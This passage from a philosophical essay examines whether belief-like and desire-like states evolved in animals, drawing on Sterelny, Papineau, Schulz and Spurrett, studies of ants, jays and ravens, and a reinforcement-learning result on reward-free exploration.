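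Matteo Mameli and Godfrey-Smith, whom Sterelny credits in a footnote, raise a harder problem. The monkey might register "eagle far away", "eagle at middle distance" and "eagle about to strike" as separate states, each with a fixed response, rather than have one eagle state with three possible responses. Sterelny answers that the recognition of a martial eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau thinks this answer is fair, but it makes decoupling depend on how finely one describes the monkey's states.

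He prefers his own test, which requires the response to vary with the animal's motivation, as with the fruit tree that can provide food or shade. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce a definite effect, such as food or warmth. A belief-like state's function is to provide information about what will satisfy whichever motivation is active in the circumstances, and it has no such effect of its own. The test still applies however much detail is added about the eagle's distance, because what the monkey does may still vary with what it wants.

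Papineau's test also excludes some knowledge that looks sophisticated. Rats that get food by pressing a lever stop pressing if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash comes before each free delivery, they keep pressing, apparently because they take the flash to be another cause of food. Sterelny and Papineau agree that this causal knowledge is not decoupled, because the experiments show the rats using it only to press levers. Papineau suggests that the knowledge may just be the rat's disposition to press when hungry, in which case no other behaviour could use it.

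### Christensen's objections

Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that Sterelny's definition of decoupled representation does not capture belief-like representation, and that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals. Sterelny conjectures that it may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states, so their views place its origin hundreds of millions of years apart.

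A worm's response to a smell shows how a definition based on response breadth could apply so widely. Suppose the worm approaches the smell when hungry, ignores it when full, and withdraws if it comes with a noxious chemical. The state that registers the smell contributes to three behaviours. If that is enough for decoupling, then to have decoupled states an animal needs only a nervous system in which one signal can alter the effect of another. If the worm's state qualifies, the definition has probably missed something about beliefs, so the second objection supports the first.

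Christensen thinks some of the theory's key ideas are right, or nearly so, and suggests ways to modify and expand it. In a 2008 outline of his research, *Model-based representation as the basis for the emergence of representationally mediated flexibility*, he complains that there is no consensus on what kind of representational processing marks the beginning of cognition. As its title suggests, his own candidate is model-based representation.

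Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny in a thesis and concludes that the account needs no major revision. He concedes that Sterelny gives few details of how simple control gradually becomes complex control, and tries to supply them. He also responds to Akins and Pollon, who argue that detection systems cannot explain much of even the most basic behaviour. Walmsley agrees with them that an animal often has to coordinate its behaviour continuously, and that the boundary between input and output can be less distinct than Sterelny indicates.

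One way to keep the definition is to treat decoupling as a matter of degree, as Spurrett does when he describes a belief-like state as decoupled "to some degree". The worm's state would then be much less decoupled than a rabbit's memory of its burrow. This seems to me the best answer to the objection that decoupled representation is everywhere, though it means giving up the idea that belief-like states began at a particular point in evolution. It does less to answer the other objection, because being able to produce many responses is not obviously what makes a state a belief. Papineau's test is more helpful there. Hunger may switch the worm's approach on and off, but the example doesn't show the worm using the smell to pursue two different ends.

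### Circadian clocks

Circadian clocks are internal rhythms that follow the time of day, and virtually all plants and animals have them, as do some bacteria. Bill Skaggs, commenting on Schulz's blog post *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making* about his book *Efficient Cognition*, suggests that these clocks may be the most primitive representations, with the levels of certain molecules standing for the time of day. Many responses tied to the clock could be tied to light instead, but the molecular levels are much more robust than light, which a passing shadow can interrupt.

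Schulz replies that it depends on how the clock works. If an organism uses light as an input to form a state that represents day or night, and then acts on that state, he counts this as representational decision making. If the organism merely reacts to an internal clock, he calls it reflexive, because he counts detecting one's own internal states as perception.

A clock is clearly decoupled from the present stimulus. In the dark, it relies entirely on the prediction part of the update formula, and light supplies the observations that correct it. It is less clear whether a clock is decoupled from any one action. One clock can control many processes, but it may do so as a house timer controls both the heating and the porch light, with a fixed response at each hour. A belief-like state must combine with other states in selecting what to do. A clock that only starts processes at set times does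 not meet this requirement, even though it would count as highly decoupled if decoupling were measured by the number of effects.

### Path integration in desert ants

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food along winding paths and then head straight home. They do this by *path integration*, keeping a running record of their direction and distance from the start. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, they get direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from the visual flow of the ground and a kind of step counting.

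An ant that has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north is 50 metres from its nest in a straight line, even if nothing in view indicates this. Its record of where the nest is draws on several senses and does not depend on seeing the nest at the time. Small errors accumulate in this record as the ant walks. *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant* explains that experienced ants compensate by using landmarks and smells, and finally by following the odour plume from the nest entrance.

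*Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants* describes how the ants use path integration to return to good feeding sites as well as to go home. An ant setting out for a familiar feeder first has to retrieve the feeder's coordinates from earlier visits. In principle, the same record of the ant's position could guide it either to the feeder or home. If the feeder were 30 metres east of the nest, the ant in the example would have to go 40 metres due south to reach it, or 50 metres roughly south-west to get home.

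If the ant does use one record to find both food and the nest, its position state passes Papineau's test, because what the ant does with the record depends on which of the two it is after. Sterelny sets a stricter standard, that a state should support a broad range of behaviour. He grants that spatial knowledge may be widespread among animals but finds no clear evidence that it meets this standard, and both of the ant's uses are ways of walking to a place. The ant supports treating decoupling as a matter of degree, since its record of position has many inputs and at least two uses, but perhaps not many more.

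### Food-caching scrub jays

Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. In 1998, the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Tony Dickinson tested whether the birds remember what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. They gave hand-raised jays sand-filled ice-cube trays, each surrounded by its own arrangement of Lego bricks. A bird could hide peanuts in one half of a tray and wax-moth larvae in the other. Jays prefer the larvae to peanuts, but the larvae rot.

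The jays hid one food, waited 120 hours, hid the other, and searched the tray 4 hours later. On some trials, the larvae had therefore been hidden for 4 hours and the peanuts for 124, and on others the reverse. One group, called Degrade, learned in training that larvae were fresh after 4 hours and rotten after 124. For a second group, Replenish, the experimenters always put fresh larvae back before the search. For a third, Pilfer, they removed larvae that had been hidden for 124 hours.

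In the tests, the experimenters took out all the food and replaced the sand, so the birds couldn't find anything by sight or smell.

| Group | First search when larvae were 4 hours old | First search when larvae were 124 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade | 80% on the larvae side | All on the peanut side |
| Replenish | All on the larvae side | All on the larvae side |
| Pilfer | All on the larvae side | 71% on the larvae side, 29% on the peanut side |

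The total number of searches followed a similar pattern. Jays might simply forget larvae faster than peanuts, but then the birds in the Replenish group should also have switched to peanuts, and they didn't. However, the groups were small. The analysis left out six of the 23 birds, including three of the eight in the Degrade group, because they hadn't stored both foods, so "80%" means four birds out of five.

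Remembering only what is where would be less impressive. *Episodic memory in animals?* compares it to a rat learning to press the left lever for water and the right lever for food, which simple association can explain. The jays also had to take account of how long ago they had hidden the larvae. They could not have relied on a circadian clock alone. *Time in mind* points out that the two delays differed by exactly five days, so the jays searched at the same time of day after both.

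Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, address another weakness. With only two places to search, a bird that avoids one will usually end up in the other, whether or not it expects to find food there. They gave jays four trays, two of which the birds had never been able to use for hiding food, and had them search after 4 or 76 hours. A bird with a fading memory should spread its searches over all four trays after the longer delay. They conclude that the results replicate the earlier findings, but only four of the eleven birds completed both tests. With so few birds, one of their standard comparisons could not have reached statistical significance, however consistent the birds were.

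The jays' memories are decoupled from the present stimulus, since they guided searches five days later in a tray with no food. Decoupling from action is harder to establish. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* lists three criteria for episodic-like memory, one of which is that the stored information does not specify its later use. This is close to Sterelny's definition. But a jay in the Degrade group might have passed the 1998 test with something simpler, such as an urge to search the larvae side that expires after a few days.

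Later work makes an expiring urge less plausible. According to *Why might animals remember?*, when jays discover that one kind of food has decayed at an unexpected rate, they change their predictions about other items of that kind. An instruction fixed at the time of hiding could not reflect what the jay learned later. The jay seems to combine a record of what it hid, and when, with separate knowledge of how fast that food rots, much as the robot in the maze combines its last belief with its knowledge of how the world changes.

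These results all concern where jays search for food, but jays also move their caches. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, confirmed that the birds preferentially move food that another bird watched them hide. A rival computer model attributed this to memory failures and stress, which was supposed to make jays hide more food in general. Thom and Clayton found no evidence that stress increases hiding. A jay that moves a cache is protecting food rather than eating it, so if it uses the same record for searching and moving, that record serves two purposes. To show that jays use the same record, an experimenter would have to change what a jay remembers about a cache and find that both its searching and its moving change to match.

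## Using the same belief-like state in many decisions

If a scrub jay uses one record of a cache both to find the food later and to move it away from a thief, it only has to form that record once. When it learns that the food has rotted, it has only one record to correct. The philosopher Armin Schulz argues that beliefs evolved because they save this kind of work, first in *The adaptive importance of cognitive efficiency* (2010) and then in his 2018 book *Efficient Cognition*.

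Sterelny and Godfrey-Smith hold that belief-like states make an animal flexible in a way that reflexes do not. Schulz thinks an animal with enough reflexes could behave just as flexibly. He counts hunger as something an animal perceives, so one reflex could send a hungry animal up a fruit tree, and another could make a hot animal lie down beneath it. On his account, beliefs evolved because they let animals do "the same things better".

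Schulz argues that relying on reflexes creates redundancy. His example is an ape deciding whether to join a coalition. A purely reflexive ape needs one link from perception to joining for when five high-ranking apes make an offer with a hand gesture, another for when they make it with an eye movement, and more for offers from an equally attractive coalition of seven low-ranking apes. An ape with belief-like states can register that an attractive coalition is present and that someone has made an offer, and it needs only one link from the combination to joining. Schulz calls this grouping of percepts "chunking".

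Suppose an attractive coalition can look 20 different ways and there are 10 ways of making an offer. The reflexive ape needs 200 links, one for each combination. The other ape needs 20 to recognise the coalition, 10 to recognise the offer and one to accept, for a total of 31. It needs fewer because it uses the same "attractive coalition" state with all 10 kinds of offer.

### Counting the entries

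The same state can also serve different needs. Suppose a rabbit has six yes-or-no cues, such as whether it hears a rustle and whether it smells fox, which together give 2⁶, or 64, possible percepts. Only five conditions of the world matter to it: a fox nearby, a hawk overhead, a rival, good grazing, and nothing of note. The rabbit has *k* needs, such as food, water and rest, one of which is most pressing at any time.

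A direct table gives an action for every percept under every need, which takes 64*k* entries. A two-stage system first assigns each of the 64 percepts to one of the five conditions, then gives an action for each condition under each need. That takes 64 + 5*k* entries.

| Needs (*k*) | Direct table | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 69 |
| 2 | 128 | 74 |
| 4 | 256 | 84 |
| 10 | 640 | 114 |

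With one need, the two-stage system has more entries than the direct table, because the rabbit still has to classify all 64 percepts and then look up what to do. With two needs, it has fewer, because the rabbit uses the same classification for both. With four needs, it is about a third the size of the direct table.

How much the rabbit saves also depends on how coarse the groups are. With *P* percepts, *C* conditions and *k* needs, the two-stage system is smaller when *k* is greater than *P*/(*P* − *C*). For 64 percepts and five conditions, this threshold is 64/59, so two needs are enough. With 60 conditions, the second stage would save nothing unless the rabbit had more than 16 needs, and if every percept required different treatment, it would save nothing however many needs the rabbit had.

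The count is also relevant to Papineau's test, which requires the response to a belief-like state to vary with the animal's motivation. If the rabbit has only one need, each of its five middle states leads to one action, and "fox nearby" could equally be read as the order "run". If it has several needs, the same state can make a well-fed rabbit bolt and a starving one keep eating with its head up. The saving therefore appears when the rabbit has several needs, which is also when a middle state can pass the test.

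A rabbit with only one need can also store less if escaping takes a complicated series of movements, because it can store the series once and let many cues trigger it. But the state those cues share is then a command to escape rather than a record of a fox. The needs in the count could also be simple drives, since the count doesn't require the rabbit to represent what food or rest is worth. Schulz argues separately for desire-like states, which he thinks can replace the table of responses with a calculation.

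### Revising the entries

Suppose foxes start waiting by the burrow. A hungry rabbit that detects a fox should now run for the brambles instead. The two-stage rabbit has to change one entry. The other rabbit has to change the entry for every percept that indicates a fox, which is about 13 if the 64 percepts are divided evenly among the five conditions. If the brambles are now the better refuge under all four needs, the two-stage rabbit has to change 4 entries and the other rabbit about 51.

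The difference is larger still for an animal that learns from experience. If the 13 fox percepts are equally common, a rabbit that revises only the entry for the percept it has just had will need to meet about 41 foxes, on average, to revise all 13 entries. The two-stage rabbit can revise its response to foxes after meeting one. Real animals often respond in the same way to similar stimuli, so they would need fewer than 41 encounters, but a fox's smell isn't similar to its outline, so learning about one this way wouldn't change the response to the other.

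Sometimes the meaning of a percept changes. If a sound that used to be harmless now signals a fox, the two-stage rabbit has to correct one entry, while the other rabbit has to correct four, one for each need. The other rabbit may therefore learn to run from the sound when hungry but still ignore it when thirsty.

### Whiten's intervening variables

The psychologist Andrew Whiten had already made a similar argument about how animals understand one another. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading* (1996), he points out that an animal can recognise another's state of mind only from the other's behaviour and its setting, so "mind-reading" must be a special way of analysing behaviour. He proposes that it involves an *intervening variable*, a single state that links several causes to several effects.

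A chimpanzee competing for a banana might notice that its rival's head is turned towards the fruit, that nothing blocks the rival's view, or that the rival was there when a keeper put the fruit down. It could have a separate rule linking each of these signs to each possible action. Or it could take them all as signs that the rival has seen the banana, and decide what to do on that basis. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, summarises the second approach as a more efficient way to represent complicated stimulus-response networks.

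Connecting four signs directly to three responses takes 12 links, but connecting them through one intermediate state takes only 7. With four signs and one response, direct connections take 4 links and the intermediate state takes 5. As with the rabbit, the intermediate state saves links only if the animal uses it for more than one response.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) looked for such a state in ravens, which protect their food caches from thieves. Ravens hid food in a room with another raven next door. When the window between the rooms was open, they finished their caches faster and went back to improve them less often than when it was covered. Each bird then learned to look through a peephole in the cover, watch a person hide cheese next door, and go and find it. In the test, the researchers covered the windows, left one peephole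 open, and played raven sounds from a loudspeaker in the empty room next door.

When the peephole was open, the nine birds that completed the test finished their caches faster (*p* = 0.012) and went back to improve them less often (*p* = 0.024) than when it was closed. They had never hidden food near an open peephole before, and they had no rival's gaze to react to. Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that the ravens grouped the open window and the open peephole together as situations in which another bird could see them.

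A shared state would not reduce the number of links needed here, because connecting two situations to two changes in behaviour takes four links with or without it. The evidence for a shared state is that the ravens changed both behaviours in a situation they had not been able to learn about as hiders. The evidence that they treated the peephole just like the window is weaker. There was no significant difference between the two, but with only nine birds the test could easily have missed one, and the difference in time taken to finish a cache was close to significant (*p* = 0.08). As a group, the ravens also did not reliably hide food in the part of the room that could not be seen through the peephole.

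The philosopher of science Elliott Sober suggested a general way to test for intervening variables in *Black box inference* (1998). *Snipping or Editing* (Andrews 2016) discusses his later proposal for chimpanzees. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees stealing food preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one, and a quiet trapdoor to a noisy one. They might have learned two unrelated rules, or both choices might depend on whether the chimpanzee expects its competitor to notice. If both depend on that expectation, a chimpanzee that makes the right choice in one task should be more likely to make it in the other, even after the experimenter allows for what it can see and hear, a correlation that unrelated rules should not produce.

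Andrews objects that a chimpanzee could link the two tasks without any idea of minds. It might think only about whether its competitor will *detect* it, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid, and this would produce the same correlation. A correlation could also appear because some chimpanzees are more careful than others, whatever rules they use.

The objection about detection matters a great deal to whether chimpanzees understand minds but much less to whether they have belief-like states, because "It will detect me" would still be one state that guides several decisions. In the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, Tad Zawidzki similarly argues that an animal could get the compression Whiten describes without any concept of belief or desire. It could group different behaviours by their shared goal, or different ways of glancing at a banana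 by their shared line of sight. Stephen Butterfill concedes in reply that not every intervening variable is a mental state. Even some sceptics accept intervening variables of some kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli hold that chimpanzees track behavioural intervening variables rather than mental ones.

These counts all leave out the work of finding good groups of signs. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck quotes Whiten's claim that mind-reading is "more economical of representational resources", but notes that the best candidates for it are large-brained primates and corvids, the family that includes ravens and jays. This suggests that discovering which signs belong together takes a lot of brain capacity, even if storing the links afterwards takes little.

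### Learning a world before knowing the goal

A result in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward, shows how reuse can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs, as opposed to the amount of storage. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) asked how much an agent must explore before it can plan well for any goal it is given later. The agent first explores without receiving any reward. It then gets a reward function, which assigns a reward to each action in each state, and must work out a policy from the data it has already collected.

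They describe an algorithm that succeeds with probability at least 1 − *p* after no more than this many episodes of exploration:

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

The terms are as follows:

- S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε is the permitted shortfall. The agent's policy must come within ε of the highest total reward that any policy can expect, when each step is worth between 0 and 1.
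- ι is the logarithm of SAH/(*p*ε), which grows slowly, and c is a fixed constant.

When ε is small, the first term dominates, so halving the permitted shortfall or doubling the number of states requires roughly four times as many episodes. The number of goals does not appear in the formula, so the same data is enough for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each new one after seeing how the agent handled the last.

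To collect the data, the agent sets itself temporary goals. For each state and step, it assigns a reward of 1 to being in that state at that step and 0 to everything else, then uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It then chooses among these policies at random, follows them, records what happens, and estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. These estimates are a world model, which the agent can combine with any reward function.

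Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn much about them, but it can safely ignore them because they hardly affect any policy's expected reward. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of ε/(2SH²), and the agent can ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it then with at least that probability. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and reaching one can add no more than H to the total reward. Ignoring all the rare ones therefore loses at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2, which is half of the permitted shortfall.

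Preparing for every goal takes more experience than learning to pursue one. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, preparing for every reward function takes at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes, or S times as many. Roughly, this is because an agent with one goal only has to learn how good each action is in each state, while an agent that may get any goal has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each of the S states.

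For the agent, as for the rabbit, a general-purpose record is worth building only if it serves many needs. In a world with 20 states and episodes of 10 steps, an algorithm that matched the lower limit would need less experience than learning each goal from scratch after about 20 goals. The guarantee for the actual algorithm is much weaker, because it contains H⁵ where the limit has H². Under that guarantee, the saving would begin only after about 20 × 10³, or 20,000, goals. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms and assume the worst case, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than estimate what a particular agent would need.

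Later work changed the method and extended it to larger worlds. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the temporary goals and the existing learning algorithm that pursues them. It adapts Fiechter's 1994 method for finding the best policy for a single task, and its agent explores to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward function. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) deals with worlds that have too many states to learn about one by one. The agent describes each state and action by *d* numerical features, and states with similar features share what it learns. For this kind of problem, *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* cites a requirement of order d³H⁶log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula doesn't include the number of states, because the agent groups states as well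 as reusing what it learns about them.

These results apply only loosely to animals. Jin and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, that the world works the same way in every episode, and that the only downside of exploration is the time it takes. A rabbit can't try every response to a fox, because some would get it killed. The bounds also cover only the amount of experience needed, not the computation needed to turn a world model and a goal into a policy.

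### Whether perception has already done the grouping

A reader of Schulz's blog post objected that even reflexes rarely respond to raw sensation. Several layers of processing may come first, such as detecting edges and blobs, and it isn't obvious how a reflex driven by one of these layers differs from a decision based on a representation. Schulz replied that perception may well have many layers, but his account needs only some distinction between perception and cognition. He is willing to treat this distinction as a matter of degree, which would make the distinction between reflexive and representational decisions a matter of degree too.

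According to a review of *Efficient Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schulz calls a state representational only if it comes after perception and can be used in inference, whereas cognitive scientists commonly find representations in early vision and movement control. If the rabbit could perceive that a fox was nearby without inferring it, Schulz would have to call its response reflexive.

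Some part of the rabbit has to sort 64 percepts into five conditions, and the whole system has 64 + 5*k* entries whether that sorting is part of perception or comes after it. The resulting state is belief-like as long as it can guide many different actions, so a visual system could produce one. A state deep inside the brain that only ever triggers running would not be belief-like.

### Decisions that reflexes might not be able to make

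Shannon Spaulding, a philosopher who questioned Schulz about the coalition example, accepts that an ape could make some decisions with or without representing its options. But she suggests that an animal makes other decisions only because it can represent its options. Schulz partly agrees, and gives a causal example. Suppose one event, *A*, causes both *B* and *C*. An animal that represents this and wants *B* can immediately try to bring about *A* rather than *C*. But he thinks a sophisticated reflexive animal could imitate this by learning quickly that *A* works and *C* doesn't.

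On that reply, the reflexive animal may still do worse on its first attempt. If shaking a branch makes fruit fall and leaves rustle, an animal that understands the connection can shake the branch the first time it wants fruit, while the reflexive animal may first waste effort on rustling leaves. When an animal gets only one chance, as in escaping a predator, getting it right the first time is a new ability, not just a more efficient version of an old one. Schulz allows that belief-like states may also have such benefits, and claims only that efficiency is a further benefit that doesn't depend on them.

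The distinction between doing new things and doing old things better is also less clear when an animal has to take account of the past. If the rabbit's best action depends on its last three percepts, a direct table must have 64³, or 262,144, entries for each need. A reflexive rabbit could in principle behave correctly if it had a separate trigger for each sequence, but no rabbit could grow or learn so many. Sterelny could reasonably say that belief-like states make this behaviour possible, and Schulz could just as reasonably say that they let the rabbit achieve it with fewer resources.

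### What a table of reflexes costs

The Notre Dame review mainly criticises the idea that an animal searches through its reflexes as if they were entries in a table. In one of Schulz's examples, an animal without representations has 16 behavioural dispositions "to store and consider", and representations reduce this to eight. But an animal that acts on reflexes doesn't consider them. A cockroach that feels a gust of air does not run through its other reflexes before it flees, so having fewer of them would not make it faster. Reflexes do use energy, but the reviewer sees no clear way to compare this with the effort of storing and manipulating information.

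The criticism refutes the claim that a smaller table makes each decision easier. If anything, the two-stage rabbit takes longer over each decision, because it has to classify what it perceives before it can look up what to do, and Schulz himself says that representational decisions tend to be slower. The criticism is less effective against the claim that a smaller table is easier to revise. Natural selection or learning has to set every entry in a table, and reset it when the world changes, whether or not the animal ever considers that entry. Changing one link instead of 13 is therefore an advantage even if storing unused links takes no resources.

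The reviewer also complains that Schulz never says how to measure efficiency. Psychologists sometimes subtract effort from performance and sometimes divide performance by effort, and the two methods can disagree. If one animal gains 100 units from its decisions and uses 50 to make them, while another gains 30 and uses 10, the first is more efficient by subtraction but the second is more efficient by division. Schulz's claim that representation saves neural resources has the same problem. His main example of neural efficiency is synaptic pruning, the loss of connections between neurons as a mammal's brain develops. The reviewer points out that pruning makes a brain more efficient only if the energy it saves outweighs any loss of performance or speed.

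A two-stage system saves no entries when the table is small enough. *How a moderate form of evolutionary psychology can clarify the study of decision-making* (2018), a University of Kansas article about Schulz's book, contrasts Charlotte Lucas, who weighs up a marriage in *Pride and Prejudice*, with ants that remove anything smelling of oleic acid, even if it is alive. The ant needs one entry for this response, while a two-stage system would need two.

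The direct table may also have fewer than 64*k* entries, because some responses don't depend on the animal's needs. If the rabbit should always run from foxes and hawks, however hungry it is, each of the roughly 26 percepts that indicate them takes only one entry. With four needs, the direct table then shrinks from 256 entries to about 178, and the two-stage system from 84 to 78. The rabbit could also combine the two designs by adding a direct reflex for each of the eight most urgent percepts. This would bring the two-stage system to 86 entries and let the rabbit react without delay when a hawk was about to strike.

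## Why desire-like states need an argument of their own

An animal could have belief-like states without having desire-like ones. The needs that make a rabbit's belief-like states useful could all be *drives*, which are internal signals that the body is no longer in a healthy state. Each drive pushes directly towards a type of behaviour, so thirst would make the rabbit drink and cold would make it shiver, without the rabbit having to weigh water against warmth.

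Sterelny thinks most animals are roughly like this. Spurrett quotes him asking what an animal could gain by acting "through preferences about drinks rather than through sensations of thirst".

### Sterelny's asymmetry

Sterelny's argument for belief-like states begins with cues that are ambiguous or faked. A cuckoo benefits from deceiving a warbler, but the warbler's kidneys would not benefit from sending its brain false signals, because the genes for both organs are passed on only if the bird reproduces. When an animal runs short of water, its body chemistry changes as a side effect. Sterelny expects natural selection to turn such side effects into signals, make the signals less noisy, and improve the mechanisms that detect them. The environment inside the body should therefore become transparent, and a simple link from cue to response should work well there.

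Drives can still conflict, as when an animal is both hungry and frightened. Sterelny suggests that a built-in order of priority can often settle the conflict. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives the example of sea slugs that eat almost anything. They would eat their own eggs too, but they release a hormone during egg-laying that inhibits feeding. Because one behaviour switches off the other, the slug doesn't need to represent its eggs as a bad meal.

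By a *preference*, Sterelny means something much more elaborate than a drive. It represents a goal in the outside world, and the agent can reason about how to reach it. His clearest examples come from chess and bridge. He thinks that humans and their extinct relatives have had preferences, and perhaps a few other species, but that even in humans much behaviour bypasses them. According to Spurrett, he still grants preferences several advantages over drives:

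- They free motivation from immediate feelings of reward.
- They make decisions more efficient when an animal has many possible behaviours.
- They let the animal manage with fewer motivational states.
- They can resolve a conflict between motives without giving the strongest one complete control.
- They can cope with changing needs, including needs that the animal's ancestors never had.

Spurrett complains that Sterelny says very little to justify some of these, such as the claim about the number of states.

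### Papineau on drives and preferences

Papineau doubts that any such list separates preferences from drives. He points out that sophisticated desires may depend on feelings too. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, "Elliott", who had lost his emotional reactions to real and imagined situations. Elliott could think about an everyday choice for half an hour without deciding.

Drives, like preferences, can aim at the outside world. The male sex drive aims at fertilisation, even though hormones turn it on and off. Many birds and mammals also acquire new wants. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, and will learn other behaviours that get it there. This value fades if reaching the landmark stops leading to food, but until then the animal wants something that no innate drive specifies.

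Sterelny argues that apes can combine motives, citing as part of his evidence chimpanzees that suppress their cries while mating, apparently to avoid being noticed. Papineau replies that any animal should be able to act on two motives at once if they call for compatible behaviours. If the behaviours are incompatible, he sees no alternative to acting on only one of the motives.

Another option is to compromise. Suppose a rabbit can feed in the open, beside some brambles, or at the mouth of its burrow, and we score each place for food and for safety on the same scale.

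| Place | Food | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Beside the brambles | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Mouth of the burrow | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Hunger alone would send the rabbit to the open field, and fear alone would keep it at the burrow. If it simply followed the stronger drive, it would miss the brambles, which are the best place overall but not the best for either food or safety. To choose the brambles, the rabbit must register how good each place is for each need and combine the two. Sterelny is therefore right that a less rigid way of resolving conflicts can be beneficial, though nothing in the example restricts that benefit to apes.

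Papineau concludes that humans and seagulls differ in degree. Humans can want more kinds of things because they can represent more kinds of things, not because they have a special kind of motivation.

### Ambiguous signals inside the body

Spurrett accepts Sterelny's explanation of belief-like states but makes three objections to his treatment of desire. He first denies that the inside of the body is transparent, because many internal signals are ambiguous even without deception. Artificial sweeteners, for example, trigger receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends partly on how much sodium is already in the body, so the same signal can have different causes.

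Other signals come from many places. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks and chin have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. A single signal for "too cold" must combine input from all these areas. Internal signals can also be late. Water takes time to get from the gut into the blood, so an animal that kept drinking until its blood returned to normal would drink too much.

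In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett adds that the body does contain some internal conflict. Genes in one individual do not always benefit from the same outcomes, and a large animal also houses other organisms, some of which may gain by manipulating its signals.

These points show that an animal may have to combine several cues to tell what its body needs, much as a warbler combines cues about an egg. But a state that tracks dehydration has the direction of fit of a belief, because it is wrong if the body has plenty of water. An animal could track its needs accurately and still respond to each one with a fixed behaviour. The first objection therefore undermines Sterelny's premise but provides little reason to have desire-like states.

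### Several ways to meet one need

Spurrett's second objection does provide such a reason. Even if an animal had perfect information about its needs, it would not automatically know what to do about them. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A dehydrated animal can drink or eat, because almost all food contains some water. Each option takes a different amount of time and energy and carries a different risk. Being eaten is also much more harmful than frequent mild hunger.

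Suppose a thirsty rabbit can drink its fill at a pond or lick dew from the grass, which gives it a third as much water. A full drink is worth *v* to it. Drinking at the pond adds a 1% chance of death, and death is as bad as losing 1,000 units, so the added risk is an average loss of 10 units. The pond is worth about *v* − 10 and the dew is worth *v*/3, so the pond is better only when *v* is more than 15. Even if the rabbit's thirst signal perfectly tracked *v*, the rabbit would still need to account for the danger and compare the two options.

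A fixed order of priority handles this badly. If thirst always comes before safety, the rabbit goes to the pond even when it is barely thirsty. If safety always comes first, it may stay away even when it is dying of thirst. Adding a threshold would help, but the right threshold changes with the number of foxes and the amount of dew. As Spurrett points out in *The Descent of Preferences*, an animal with a strict ranking cannot trade a small loss in one respect for a large gain in another.

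He accepts that animals may simplify their decisions by switching between modes, such as foraging and defending territory. But an animal still has to choose between options within a mode. Herring gulls, for example, prefer to brood some eggs over others, depending on their size, shape, position, colour and texture. It also has to decide when to change modes. Very hungry animals, for instance, often tolerate dangers that would make well-fed ones stop foraging.

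### How much a desire must involve

Spurrett's third objection is that Sterelny sets out to explain the wrong thing. Spurrett thinks the core of the everyday idea of desire is strength of motivation. When somebody can do only one of two things, they do the one they want more. This requires some measure of how rewarding each option is, but it doesn't require a plan. Planning depends mainly on the ability to represent things. An agent simulates the results of its actions and evaluates them with the same sensitivity to reward that it uses in ordinary experience. An animal could therefore be sensitive to reward without being able to plan.

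This criticism of Sterelny seems right. His standard would exclude an animal that adjusts its willingness to approach a pond according to how thirsty it is, unless it also reasons about means and ends. But Spurrett's notion of preference in *The Descent of Preferences* is perhaps too permissive for the present question. He describes preferences as rankings of the actions available in a given situation, and he allows that evolution might have fixed them in an animal that cannot learn.

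A table could contain such a ranking by listing, for each situation, how strongly to favour going left, going right and staying put, without any information about what these actions lead to. This ranking would not be desire-like, because it would concern actions rather than outcomes. Spurrett gives a good reason for animals to be sensitive to reward, but a further reason is needed for them to store what outcomes are worth rather than which actions to take.

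### Computing responses instead of storing them

In *The benefits of rule following* (2013), Schulz gives a reason why organisms might need desire-like states. He contrasts drive-based organisms, which react by reflex, with desire-based organisms, which consult an explicit internal state that specifies what they ought to do. Desire-based organisms can follow a rule, so they don't have to memorise a large set of connections between states of the world and actions. In a passage from his later book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he compares storing one function with storing a table of all its inputs and outputs. For example, somebody who can multiply doesn't have to memorise the product of every pair of numbers.

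Unlike desire-like states, belief-like states save entries by grouping percepts. *The Evolution of Conative Representational Decision Making*, Schulz's book chapter on desire-like states, attributes their benefits to patterns in how the organism reacts to the world, not to patterns in the states of the world it reacts to. Even if every condition calls for a different response, one rule may be enough to generate all the responses.

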